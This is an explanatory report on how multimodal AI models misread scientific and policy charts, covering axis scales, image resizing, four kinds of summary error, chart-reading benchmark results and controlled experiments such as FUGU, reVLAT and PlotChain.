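# Errors when AI models summarize scientific and policy figures for decision makers

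## What a figure encodes and how a model puts it into words

A multimodal model, also called a vision-language model (VLM), is an AI model that takes images as well as text. It can describe a graph from a scientific paper or a government report in a sentence, for example that infections fell by a third after a rule took effect. Officials, clinicians and researchers act on such sentences, sometimes without looking at the graph. The sentence can be wrong even when the graph is right, because the model may misread an axis, swap two lines, leave out the margin of error or name a cause that the data cannot establish. Researchers have asked how often these errors happen, whether they lean toward the conclusion a reader would expect, and which checks catch them. Understanding this research takes some knowledge of how a graph represents numbers and how a model reads them.

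### How a figure carries numbers

Most charts show a number as a position along an axis, such as the end of a bar or a point on a line. Labeled tick marks give the values at certain positions, and when a point falls between two ticks, the reader has to judge how far along the gap it lies. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal differences in value, so a point that lies a fraction f of the way from a lower tick at a to an upper tick at b has the value a + f × (b − a).

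On a logarithmic scale, two points a given distance apart differ by the same factor wherever they lie on the axis, as the University of Cambridge's *Logarithms and log scales*, a tutorial on charts of material properties, explains. A point that lies a fraction f of the way from tick a to tick b therefore has the value a × (b/a)^f. Halfway between the ticks for 10 and 100, the value is 10 × √10, or about 31.6. Someone who reads the axis as linear gets 55, which is 74% too high. The error is zero at the ticks, so comparing a few points at labelled ticks with the data would not reveal it. The misreading also keeps the points in the right order, since a higher point still has a higher value.

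Bars also represent values by their length, which misleads when the axis does not start at zero. Suppose an axis starts at 90 and two bars stand for 92 and 96. The tick labels show that the values differ by about 4%, but the bars are 2 and 6 units high, so the second looks three times as large as the first.

Published bar charts can exaggerate differences when their axes start above zero. Government Analysis Function's *Data visualisation* (2022), guidance for people in the UK government who design charts, cites a Treasury chart of inflation with an axis that started at 8%. Inflation fell from 11.1% in October 2022 to 10.1% in January 2023, a drop of about 9% in the rate, but the January bar was about a third shorter than the October bar. Government Analysis Function's *Bar charts* cites a chart that compares 6 million enrolments in a US health insurance scheme with a goal of 7.066 million.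 Its axis started at 5.4 million, so the goal's bar was nearly 2.8 times as tall as the enrolment bar for a number 18% larger.

The guidance therefore tells designers never to cut the axis of a bar chart. It allows a cut on a line chart, with a symbol to mark the break, because people read lines differently from bars. In its example, a chart of childhood vaccination in England, the line looks almost flat on an axis from 0 to 100%. A cut axis makes it easier to see the fall in vaccination after a 1998 article, since retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. So a cut axis can be the better design if the reader notices the cut.

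A chart with several lines usually needs a legend, which matches each colour or line style to a name. Some charts also have two vertical axes. The Government Analysis Function advises against these. Its example plots UK employment (about 76% in 2022) on the left axis and unemployment (about 4%) on the right. A reader who applies one axis to both lines could conclude that unemployment was higher than employment from 2009 to 2015.

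The title, caption and footnotes state what the chart measures, in which units, where and when. UK guidance puts titles, sources and footnotes in the text of the page, not in the image, so that people who have difficulty reading text in images can still use them. The guidance accepts that anyone who copies the image will not get that information with it. A user who pastes such a chart into a chatbot may therefore give the model bars and numbers without saying what they measure.

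Many scientific and official figures also show how uncertain their numbers are. Designers use error bars (short lines through a point), shaded bands around a line, and fan charts, in which the band usually widens as a forecast extends further into the future. Marks that look the same can stand for different measures. One error bar may show a standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, and another a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value. Readers can tell them apart only from the caption or the text. The Government Analysis Function's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018) describes a fan chart from the Bank of England's November 2017 inflation report that has a central line for the past but, to prevent misinterpretation, none for the future. A summary that gave a single forecast figure from that chart would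 add a number the Bank chose not to show.

### From pixels to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It then adjusts each vector based on the others, so the vector for a patch containing part of a curve can include information about a tick label elsewhere in the image. The joining mechanism converts the vectors into visual tokens, which the language model can use alongside words.

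The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At step i it computes the probability

p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q),

where t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens it has already written, v stands for the visual tokens and q for the prompt. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. When a model writes that a bar stands at 46, the number comes out of this process, and no ruler has touched the axis. Some systems do offer tool use, in which the model can crop, enlarge or measure the image and run code. Without it the model answers from one look.

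Detail can disappear before the encoder starts, because many systems shrink large images. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude processes images in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, up to a maximum number. An image of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels shrinks to 2,576 × 1,449 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1,456 × 819 on the others. A tick label 20 pixels high ends up about 13 pixels high in the first case and under 8 in the second. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible.

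Depending on the user's settings, the same model can also receive very different amounts of detail from the same chart. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. The default for its GPT-6 Astra model keeps an image at its original size in all but extreme cases. The "high" setting reduces a 2,048 × 2,048 image to 1,600 × 1,600, and "low" fits it into 512 × 512. Google's *Vision understanding* describes a similar choice, from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image.

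The joining step may compress the picture further. Google's open model Gemma 3 turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token then covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. If an axis from 0 to 100 ran the full height of the image, each token would span 6.25 units of it. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each block of 2 × 2 vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *VTCBench* (2025) reports 784 tokens for an image of the same size, so each token would span about 3.6 units of the axis. Reading errors can be smaller than these spans because a vector can also encode where a line passes within its square, but the model has to recover that detail from a blend of several patch vectors.

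*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where a reading can fail: the encoding of the image, the transfer of that information to the language model, and the language model's own processing. All three failures look the same to a reader, who sees only a wrong number in a fluent sentence. OpenAI warns of weaknesses with small text, tasks that need precise positions, and graphs in which colours or solid, dashed and dotted lines vary. Anthropic says the positions Claude reports are approximate.

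In Qwen 2.5 VL, the language model receives the patch vectors and the words of the prompt in one sequence and treats both alike, as *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) explains. Anything in the sequence can affect the next word. When a user uploads a PDF, the sequence also includes the document's own text. Claude receives an image of each page together with the text extracted from it, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*, and OpenAI's API works the same way. This often helps, because a sentence near the chart may give the exact value. But a phrase such as "a sharp decline" in the abstract can also shape the description of a line that barely falls. A model's prior expectation is the answer it would give from its training or the surrounding text, without looking at the figure.

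In some cases the figure never reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyses charts in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but processes only the text of PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages and of non-PDF documents such as Word files. OpenAI's *File inputs* states that the company's developer interface does not pass on charts embedded in Word or PowerPoint files, and recommends converting them to PDF first. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, an undated help page, says that ChatGPT reads charts inside PDFs only for customers on the Enterprise plan, though the company may extend this to others. Many policy reports run past 100 pages. A model can still write a confident paragraph about the charts in such a report by using the report's text about them, and the paragraph may give no sign that the charts were missing.

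### Four errors a summary can contain

An invented example helps distinguish the errors. Suppose an environment agency has a line chart of nitrate in two rivers. Since 2022, farms along the North River have had a limit on fertiliser, while farms along the South River have not. The law allows at most 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre where a town draws drinking water, and one town draws its water from the North River. On the chart, nitrate in the North River falls from 52 in 2021 to 46 in 2025, with a 95% band of 41 to 51 around the 2025 value. In the South River, it falls from 49 to 43 over the same years.

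An official who reads the chart correctly keeps the water intake open, continues monthly sampling because the band still reaches above 50, and gives the clean-up fund to the North River, which carries more nitrate. The official does not extend the fertiliser limit on this evidence, because nitrate fell by 6 in both rivers though only one had the limit. Each sentence below would change one of these decisions.

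| Error | Sentence in the summary | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Nitrate in the North River stood at 51 mg per litre in 2025. | Closes the water intake |
| Wrong relation | The South River carries more nitrate than the North River. | Spends the clean-up fund on the South River |
| Lost uncertainty | At 46 mg per litre, the North River is now within the legal limit. | Ends monthly sampling |
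| Unsupported conclusion | The fertiliser limit cut nitrate by 6 mg per litre. | Extends the limit to the whole country |

The wrong value here comes from mistaking the top edge of the band for the line. A wrong relation is a false trend or ranking, and it can occur even when the model has every value right. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (Duan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the mistakes that multimodal models make with charts. It describes a model that reads A as 79 and B as 60, then concludes that A is smaller. The paper separates such failures from misread values, and has a further category for conclusions reached without using all the relevant parts of the chart.

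The errors in the last two sentences of the table are harder to catch. The number 46 is correct, and so is the subtraction that gives 6, so a colleague who checked every number against the chart would let both sentences through. The colleague would object to the third sentence only if they knew that the band matters, and to the fourth only if they looked at the other river and asked what would have happened without the rule.

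The UK Department for Transport estimated that between 220 and 250 people died in drink-drive accidents in Great Britain in 2016, with a central estimate of 230. A summary that says only "230 people died" omits the range, and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* notes that some users mistake a lone figure for the true and only value. The department also compared road casualties in the years ending September 2016 and September 2017, which the Government Analysis Function uses as an example of careful commentary. Total casualties fell by a statistically significant amount. Deaths also fell, but by so little that natural variation could explain it. A summary can correctly say that road deaths fell, but the figures do not support the conclusion that the roads became less deadly.

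### Routes to the decision maker

A model's description of a figure reaches decision makers most directly through a briefing. An official uploads a report to the model, asks for the main findings and copies a sentence from the answer into a note for a minister or a board. That sentence may be the only version of the figure the minister or board sees, although anyone who doubts it can check the report.

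A literature review takes numbers from many papers and often combines them into one estimate. Some papers show a result only as a graph, so reviewers have long had to measure points off images by hand, and a model can now do it for them. If a value is misread, no reader will recognise the error in the combined estimate. A misread error bar can give a study too much or too little weight, because reviewers usually give more weight to studies with smaller standard errors.

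In an automated research system, models search for papers, run analyses, plot the results and write them up. A model may read a chart that another part of the system drew and use that reading to choose the next experiment. Unless someone has built in a check, the first person to see the result sees only the finished text.

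## How accurately models read charts in benchmark tests

Researchers measure how well models read charts mainly through chart question answering, in which a model answers a question about a chart and a grader compares its answer with a known one. A benchmark is a fixed set of these questions with rules for scoring the answers. In 2026, leading models scored around 90% on a well-known benchmark of charts from scientific papers. On a newer benchmark of charts that doctors, engineers and traders use at work, the best score was 45% that summer and about 72% in November. The two benchmarks use different charts, set different tasks and grade numbers differently, so neither score shows how often models read charts correctly in general.

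### How a benchmark grades a number

If a bar is labeled 37, the answer to "How high is this bar?" is 37. Without the label, a careful reader might say 36 or 38, so the test designer has to decide which answers count as right.

Some benchmarks accept any answer within a fixed percentage of the true value. If the true value is x and the model answers y, the answer passes when

|y − x| / |x| ≤ m,

where m is the margin, for example 0.05 for 5%. ChartQA, an older and widely used benchmark, allows a margin of this kind, as Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ChartMuseum*, point out.

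Percentage margins are a poor way to score chart readings. Someone who reads an axis from 0 to 100 by eye tends to be wrong by a similar number of units anywhere along it, but a 5% margin allows 4 units at 80 and only 0.2 units at 4. If the answer is the year 2020, a 5% margin allows an error of 101 years. An answer within the margin can also lead to the wrong decision. In the example of the two rivers, the law allowed 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre. If the true value were 49, a reading of 51 would be about 4% too high and would pass, but the agency would close the water intake.

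The same model answers can get different scores depending on how much error a benchmark allows. Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, has experts set an acceptable range for each question in its Chartography benchmark. One question asks for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The answer is 100.5 cm, and the expert accepts 100 to 101 cm. A 5% margin would accept roughly 95.5 to 105.5 cm, a range ten times as wide. For a contour map of wind speeds, Surge AI describes an answer near 150 miles per hour with an accepted range of 140 to 150. A 5% margin would accept roughly 142.5 to 157.5, which excludes the low end of the expert's range and includes speeds above it.

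Other benchmark designers avoid the problem. In CharXiv, published in 2024, Wang, Xia and colleagues ask for an exact number to a stated precision. Tang and colleagues left out questions that require a numerical estimate from an unlabelled chart and asked for comparisons instead. Their scores are easier to trust as a result, but they don't measure how closely a model can read a point between two ticks, which a literature review often requires.

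Language models usually grade the answers, because a correct answer can be written in several ways. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference answer and mark it right or wrong. Its marks matched those of human graders on 98.5% of a sample of 400 questions. The 1.5% disagreement hardly matters when a model scores 47%, but it could account for a quarter of the remaining errors when a model scores 94%.

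### Rising scores on scientific charts

To make CharXiv, graduate students picked 2,323 varied charts from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals publish them. Each chart has four descriptive questions, such as what the axis label is or how many ticks the axes have, and one reasoning question, which requires combining several parts of the chart. For example, the reasoning question for a chart of Google searches for cough and fever is which country's line bounced noticeably shortly after April.

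Wang and colleagues built the benchmark because they suspected that older ones overstated models' abilities. They took 174 questions from three older benchmarks and wrote new questions about the same charts. The score of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on the new ones. Most other open models also scored lower, while the scores of the leading commercial models changed little. The researchers attributed the drops to the open models having trained on charts and questions very similar to those in the older tests.

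In 2024, GPT-4o answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions in the CharXiv benchmark correctly, the best result for a model, compared with 80.5% for people. The gap was wider on questions whose answer was a number that might not appear in the chart, where GPT-4o scored 34.5% and people scored 83.4%. GPT-4o also got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right without seeing the chart, by guessing from the question.

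Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.4% in November 2025, according to Kellogg (2025), who transcribed the company's table of results. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them, according to a table on the website jc-aiwiki that draws on Anthropic's own report. The previous model in that table, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 80.5% and 89.9%. The best models now score higher than the people in the original study, who scored 80.5%, but this is weak evidence that they read charts better than a careful person. The questions needed no specialist knowledge, and Wang and colleagues thought mistakes by participants or the automated grader might explain why people did not score higher.

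CharXiv is close to saturation, meaning that scores are almost too high to distinguish good models from better ones. According to Surge AI, many of the remaining misses on the established chart benchmarks appear to come from errors in the answer keys. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes Chartography among its multimodal tests and no longer includes CharXiv.

A model can also score high on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues published the answers for 1,000 of CharXiv's charts and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. Researchers can check for the problem with a held-out test, whose items were never public and so could not have been in any model's training data. Mercor, which also sells data to AI developers, runs an extended version of CharXiv for this purpose. Four models that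 score between 92% and 95% on the public benchmark score about 83% on Mercor's version.

| Model | Public CharXiv | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 9.2 |

Memorised answers would produce this pattern, as would training on many questions in CharXiv's style, which would make a model better at the benchmark than at reading charts in general. The model with the highest public score also has the largest drop, which fits both explanations, but four models are too few to show a trend.

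The gap could also arise without memorising. The public version on Mercor's site has 5,000 tasks, which matches 1,000 charts with five questions each. If so, four in five questions are descriptive and fairly easy. A model that got 97% of the descriptive questions and 85% of the reasoning questions right would score 94.6% overall. If the held-out version contained mostly reasoning questions, the same model would score not much above 85% on it. Mercor may also have written harder questions or made errors in its answer key. Such errors cannot explain the whole gap, because Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 86.4% on the held-out version, so a model can find the expected answer to at least that share of the questions.

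Mercor's leaderboard does not describe how the company wrote the new questions or what mix it used, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributes. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the result, because developers have more reason to buy new data if their models do worse on new questions. Still, a model reading a chart from a report published last week is in the same position as one answering the held-out questions, so 83% is a more cautious starting point than 94%.

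### Reading the labels and reading the picture

A model can often answer a question about a chart by reading the words and numbers printed on it. Tang and colleagues tested how often this works on the ChartQA benchmark, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had the model write down all the text in each image without knowing the question, then answer from that text alone. It got 74.1% right this way, compared with 87.4% when it saw the images, so most of the benchmark tested whether the model could read labels.

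For ChartMuseum, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, 13 computer science researchers wrote 1,162 questions about charts from 184 websites, without help from language models. When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0%, while people scored 93%. The human score is based on the majority answers of three people on each of 100 questions, so one person working alone might do somewhat worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 61.3% to 15.2% when it had only the text from the charts.

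Models struggled most with questions that a reader answers by eye, such as which of several lines rises fastest. On the ChartMuseum leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 87.8% on questions about text and 53.3% on visual ones, where people score 98.2%. Tang and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on charts they drew without text. The model's accuracy fell steadily as the number of histograms in an image rose from four to nine, while people's accuracy barely changed. Many scientific figures have that many panels.

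Models have improved on this benchmark too. GPT-5-mini still leads the official leaderboard with 63.3%, but the leaderboard has not kept up with new releases, and Surge AI reports that several models now exceed 80%. That is below the 93% that people score. The benchmark does not test estimates from unlabelled axes.

### Charts that professionals use

Surge AI designed Chartography to cover work that ChartMuseum left out. Clinicians, engineers, scientists and finance professionals wrote questions about charts from their own fields, and other experts reviewed each question. The charts include Kaplan–Meier curves, which show what share of patients is still alive at each point after treatment, and contour maps, whose lines join places with the same value. They also include wind roses, which show how often and how hard the wind blows from each direction, and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as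 bands of different widths. Many questions require reading several values and then doing a calculation.

When Surge AI launched Chartography in summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 45%, and most models scored between about 10% and 40%. Models that do well on CharXiv can do badly on Chartography. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.5% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools and 15.9% on Chartography, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9% and 34.8%. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said the model could extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures. Fable 5 can do this for some figures, but it failed about two in three of Chartography's questions.

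On the leaderboard of Surge AI's *Chartography*, Gemini 4 Argon had scored 71.6% by 23 November, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. The leaderboard lists a reasoning setting for each model but no tools, so the models probably worked without them. Models score higher when they can crop and measure the image. Surge AI has published all the tasks, so developers can now train on them or on similar ones. Such training could explain part of the rise in scores since summer, as with CharXiv, and a held-out version of the benchmark would help show how much.

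Scores on these charts vary widely, even among models of the same generation from the same company. GPT-6 Astra scores 71%, GPT-6 Sol 53.6% and GPT-6 Luna 29.1%. An official who has read that GPT-6 is good at charts may be using Luna, which gets most of these questions wrong.

Surge AI sorted the failures into five groups, though without counting how many fell into each:

- **Missed elements.** Thin, faint or overlapping marks go unnoticed. In one Sankey diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector and missed three thinner flows beside it.
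- **Wrong value from the right feature.** A model follows the correct curve but reads its peak two gridlines too low, or places a town in the neighbouring band of a contour map.
- **Complex geometry.** Three-dimensional surface plots had some of the lowest scores. No model used the projected gridlines that help people read such plots, and the answers scattered around the true values.
- **Conventions of the field.** One task asked for the size of a riprap apron, a bed of stones that stops water from a pipe washing away the soil. The flow was below the range of the plotted curve, and engineers in that case use the curve's lowest value. Most models extended the curve instead, and one made up a formula.
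- **Errors that carry through.** A model picks the right curve and the right formula, misreads one input and calculates a wrong result. Some models also rounded each reading along the way, even when the prompt asked for precision.

The last kind of error is hard for a reader to notice because most of the model's explanation is correct. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Surge AI found that models often kept their first misreading and based further reasoning on it, and that some models cost several times more per question without reading the charts more accurately.

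Models also struggled to estimate numbers, and to tell the direction of a flow, in a test of scientific visualizations, which look quite unlike ordinary charts. These images show, for example, the flow of air around a wing or the inside of a body from a scan. Do, Ta and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Scientific Visualization Literacy*, gave six models 49 questions about 18 such images and compared the results with those of 485 people. A Gemini model did best and beat the human average, while the three open models fell below it. The test is meant for the general public, so a score above the human average does not show that a model reads these images as well as a scientist in the field.

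### Getting it right every time

Most benchmark scores record how often a model is right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) also measures whether models are right consistently. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated tries and all the related questions.

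Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Most of the questions are not about charts, and the researchers selected them partly because at least one model had failed on the original version, so the error rates do not carry over to briefings. The results do suggest that when a model reads one chart correctly, this is limited evidence that it will read the next one correctly, even if the two look alike.

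Small error rates also add up over a document. Suppose a model reads 97% of charts correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all 20 charts in a report correctly is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 83% accuracy, the chance is about 2%. Real errors probably cluster in the harder charts, which would make an error-free report more likely than this, but a model that scores in the nineties could still misread at least one chart in many long reports.

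### What an average score leaves out

A benchmark question specifies what to read in a chart, sometimes down to one value on a named line in a named panel. When a model writes a briefing, it has to select what to report. Of the errors in the river example, these benchmarks therefore mostly test for wrong values and wrong relations, and much less for lost uncertainty and unsupported conclusions.

Grading each reading as right or wrong does not show the size or direction of an error. Suppose three models each read ten charts on which the true value is 50, and each gets eight right. The first model reads the other two as 40 and 60, the second reads both as 60, and the third reads both as 500. All three score 80%, but their average readings are 50, 52 and 140. A reviewer would probably notice the readings of 500 but might miss the readings of 60, which look plausible.

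The second model's errors are directional, meaning that they fall more often on one side of the truth. Averaging over more charts reduces scatter but does not remove directional error. To detect it, researchers need to calculate the signed error, y − x, for each answer and compare it with the answer the model would give without seeing the chart. Some have made counterfactual versions of chart tests for this, in which they change the data and check whether the model's answer changes too.

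Most scores also do not distinguish a model that confidently states a wrong number from one that warns that the line is too faint to read. Neither response gets credit, though the warning would prompt an official to check the chart. CharXiv tests a simple form of this distinction, since one in four of its descriptive questions asks about something the chart does not have. In 2024, one open model, IDEFICS 2 Chatty, gave wrong responses to nearly 90% of such questions about missing titles and axis labels. But a missing title is easier to recognise than a doubtful reading, so a model that passes this test may still write "46" for a point that a careful reader would only place between 44 and 48.

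## Controlled experiments on axes, scales and misleading designs

A benchmark score shows how often a model misreads charts, but not why. To find the causes, researchers draw their own charts and change one thing at a time, such as the number of points or the direction of an axis. Some experiments identify the step at which a reading fails. Others present the same data in an ordinary chart and in a misleading one, which plots true data but has a design that invites a false reading.

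### Where a reading goes wrong

Duan and colleagues recount tests in which older models answered 87% of a set of chart questions correctly when given the underlying data along with the chart, but only 31% when given the chart alone. The models could mostly reason about the numbers but struggled to read them off the chart.

Tartaglini and colleagues built a test called FUGU to find out which step fails. It has 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots, each with 1 to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number coordinates on axes from 0 to 8. The questions cover the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two points, the highest or lowest point, and the average position. Three open models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly. All three always counted correctly when the plot had one point and never when it had 16.

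The researchers then asked each model to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2 got 91% right on the simplest plots and 20% on crowded ones, while InternVL3 stayed close to 100%. When LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision received the correct coordinates, their answers improved substantially. Their own lists helped much less and sometimes made their answers worse. Most of their wrong answers therefore came from misreading the plot, and the arithmetic that followed was largely sound.

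Tartaglini and colleagues used linear probes to find out whether the visual encoder had missed a point's position or the transfer to the language model had lost it. A linear probe is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside a model at one stage and computes a guess from them, here the coordinates of a particular shape. The researchers fitted the probes on 1,200 images and tested them on 400 others with new combinations of coordinates. If a formula this simple gets the position right, the encoder must hold that information in an accessible form.

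The probes recovered every position from the visual encoders of all three models, even when the model gave a wrong answer. They did worse on the language models. Their accuracy fell sharply and stayed low in LLaVA-OneVision, but remained fairly high in InternVL3, the best of the three at listing coordinates. This suggests that the main weakness is the transfer of information from the visual encoder to the language model.

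Probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on two plots that differed in, for example, the position of a point, copied some of the internal vectors from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed to match the first plot. At the very start of the encoder, copying only the vectors for the patches that contained points always changed the answer, because this amounts to pasting the points into the other image. Deeper in the encoder this worked less often, and copying a whole layer worked better than copying either the point patches or the rest, because the encoder had by then spread the information about a point across the image. The information stayed more concentrated in InternVL3, which may have made it easier for the language model to use.

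The plots in FUGU are much easier to read than most published figures. A probe only has to distinguish 64 grid positions, so its perfect score doesn't show that the encoder records whether a point lies 40% or 60% of the way between two ticks. Supplying the coordinates also made the models worse at judging overall patterns, such as whether two variables are strongly correlated or which of up to 128 points is an outlier. Training on 100,000 similar examples raised the three models' scores to only 78–86% on a test that a careful person should find easy.

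Leading commercial models had largely solved this kind of reading by 2025. GPT-5 got every position right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right. But GPT-5 found the average position in only 19.7% of cases. The study limited answers to 1,000 tokens. If that limit applied to GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, the model may have run out of tokens.

### What 309 wrong answers had in common

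Duan and colleagues studied AI models' failures by reading the models' explanations of their answers. They used reVLAT, a version of a standard test of how well people read charts, with new data so that models could not answer from memory. It has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL each answered every question five times, with the options in different orders. The models also explained each answer and listed the places in the image they had focused on. Of the 1,060 answers, 309 were wrong, and the researchers sorted these into four groups.

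| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The model misunderstands the question or a vague word in it | Asked for a range, it subtracts two individual values |
| Visual perception | It misreads a colour or value, or focuses on the wrong element | It reads a value of 50 as 40 |
| Visual reasoning | It draws a wrong conclusion from what it has read | It ranks the category with the taller bar lower |
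| Coherence | It contradicts itself, or its answer depends on the order of the options | It explains that A is greater than B, then chooses B |

People also make errors of the first two kinds. Duan and colleagues consider the other two specific to machines, though people contradict themselves too. One wrong answer can combine several errors. Asked how many Asian countries have slower internet than South Korea, Claude put South Korea at about 14.5 megabits per second. It then listed ten slower countries but answered 11. The list wrongly included China and Vietnam, both of which it had read as 16.8. Without them, the list has eight countries, which is the correct number, so the model's readings were good enough to answer the question.

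Errors were most common in charts with many coloured segments. Claude answered 46.7% of questions about pie charts correctly, compared with 74.7% overall, and Qwen3-VL answered 52% correctly on stacked bar charts, compared with 86.4% overall. These charts require a reader to match a colour to a name while judging a size. Claude's errors on them were mostly misread values, whereas more of its errors on line and area charts came from faulty reasoning and self-contradiction.

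The sorting relies on what the models wrote about their own answers, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. When a model draws a wrong conclusion without stating any numbers, the researcher has to guess whether it misread a value or compared two values badly. The categories are a useful list of what to look for in a summary, but they are weaker evidence about causes than the FUGU experiments.

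Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. GPT-5 got only 49% right in the study by Duan and colleagues. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a new version of the same test, with different charts and questions, and found that GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than people. Showing the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step did not significantly raise their scores. The title of *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) states a similar result for an earlier change of model. Switching to a newer model will therefore probably reduce misreadings of ordinary charts more than improving the prompt will.

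### Engineering plots and logarithmic axes

Many figures in technical reports require several readings and a calculation. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tests AI models on this task with 450 engineering plots of 15 kinds, such as curves of how a metal stretches under load or how a circuit responds to different frequencies. A program drew each plot from known parameters, so the correct answers are exact. Each number has its own margin of error, based on how precisely a person could read it from the plot. Ravishankara scored both the final answers and intermediate readings, called checkpoints.

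Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got about 80% of the individual numbers right, and GPT-4o got 62%. When every final answer for a plot had to be right, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72%, GPT-4.1 68%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61% and GPT-4o 32%.

The hardest plots showed the response of a bandpass filter, a circuit that lets through a band of frequencies. Models had to give the frequency at the peak and the width of the band, measured between the two points where the curve is 3 decibels below the peak. No model got both answers right for any of these plots. Small errors in reading the two points can cause a large error in the width. If the points lie at 900 and 1,100 hertz, the band is 200 hertz wide. A model that reads the first point 2% too low and the second 2% too high gets 882 and 1,122 hertz, and a width of 240 hertz, which is 20% too large. The same problem affects any summary that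 subtracts two similar numbers, for example to report the effect of a treatment.

The checkpoints help locate some failures. GPT-4o got 68% of the intermediate readings right but only 57% of the final answers, which suggests that it often read the plot correctly and then made a mistake in the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 77% of the readings and 83% of the final answers right, but it didn't necessarily calculate correctly from wrong readings, because some final answers don't depend on the checkpoints and may be easier to read. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of where a model fails.

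Four of the 15 kinds of plot in PlotChain have at least one logarithmic axis, but the results don't show that such axes are hard in themselves. Models got 72% to 90% of the final answers right on plots of how strongly a circuit passes each frequency, but only 7% to 23% on bandpass plots. Both kinds have a logarithmic frequency axis, so the scale can't explain the gap. Models also did badly on frequency spectra drawn on a linear axis, getting 25% to 50% right. Isolating the effect of the scale would require drawing the same data on both kinds of axis and asking the same question about each. PlotChain has no such pairs, so how often models mistake a logarithmic axis for a linear one remains an open question.

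### The same data in two charts

Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested misleading designs in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, using data from the ChartQA benchmark to draw 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight designs. The two charts in a pair show the same numbers and differ only in the misleading feature. In one design, the vertical axis runs upside down, so a rising line seems to fall. In another, the axis of a bar chart starts above zero. A third stretches or squashes the chart, which changes how steep a line looks.

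Ten models answered a question about each of the 1,600 charts, such as how large the difference between two bars is, by choosing from a seven-point scale. The prompts did not mention that a chart might be misleading, because ordinary users rarely suspect this. A model that reads the numbers correctly should give the same answer to both charts in a pair.

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether a design had an effect. The test takes the difference between the two answers in each pair and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction. It compares the total rank of the upward shifts with that of the downward shifts. If the design had no effect, the totals should be similar. The researchers counted a model as misled when a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They ran 80 tests, so about four would have come out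 positive even if no design had any effect.

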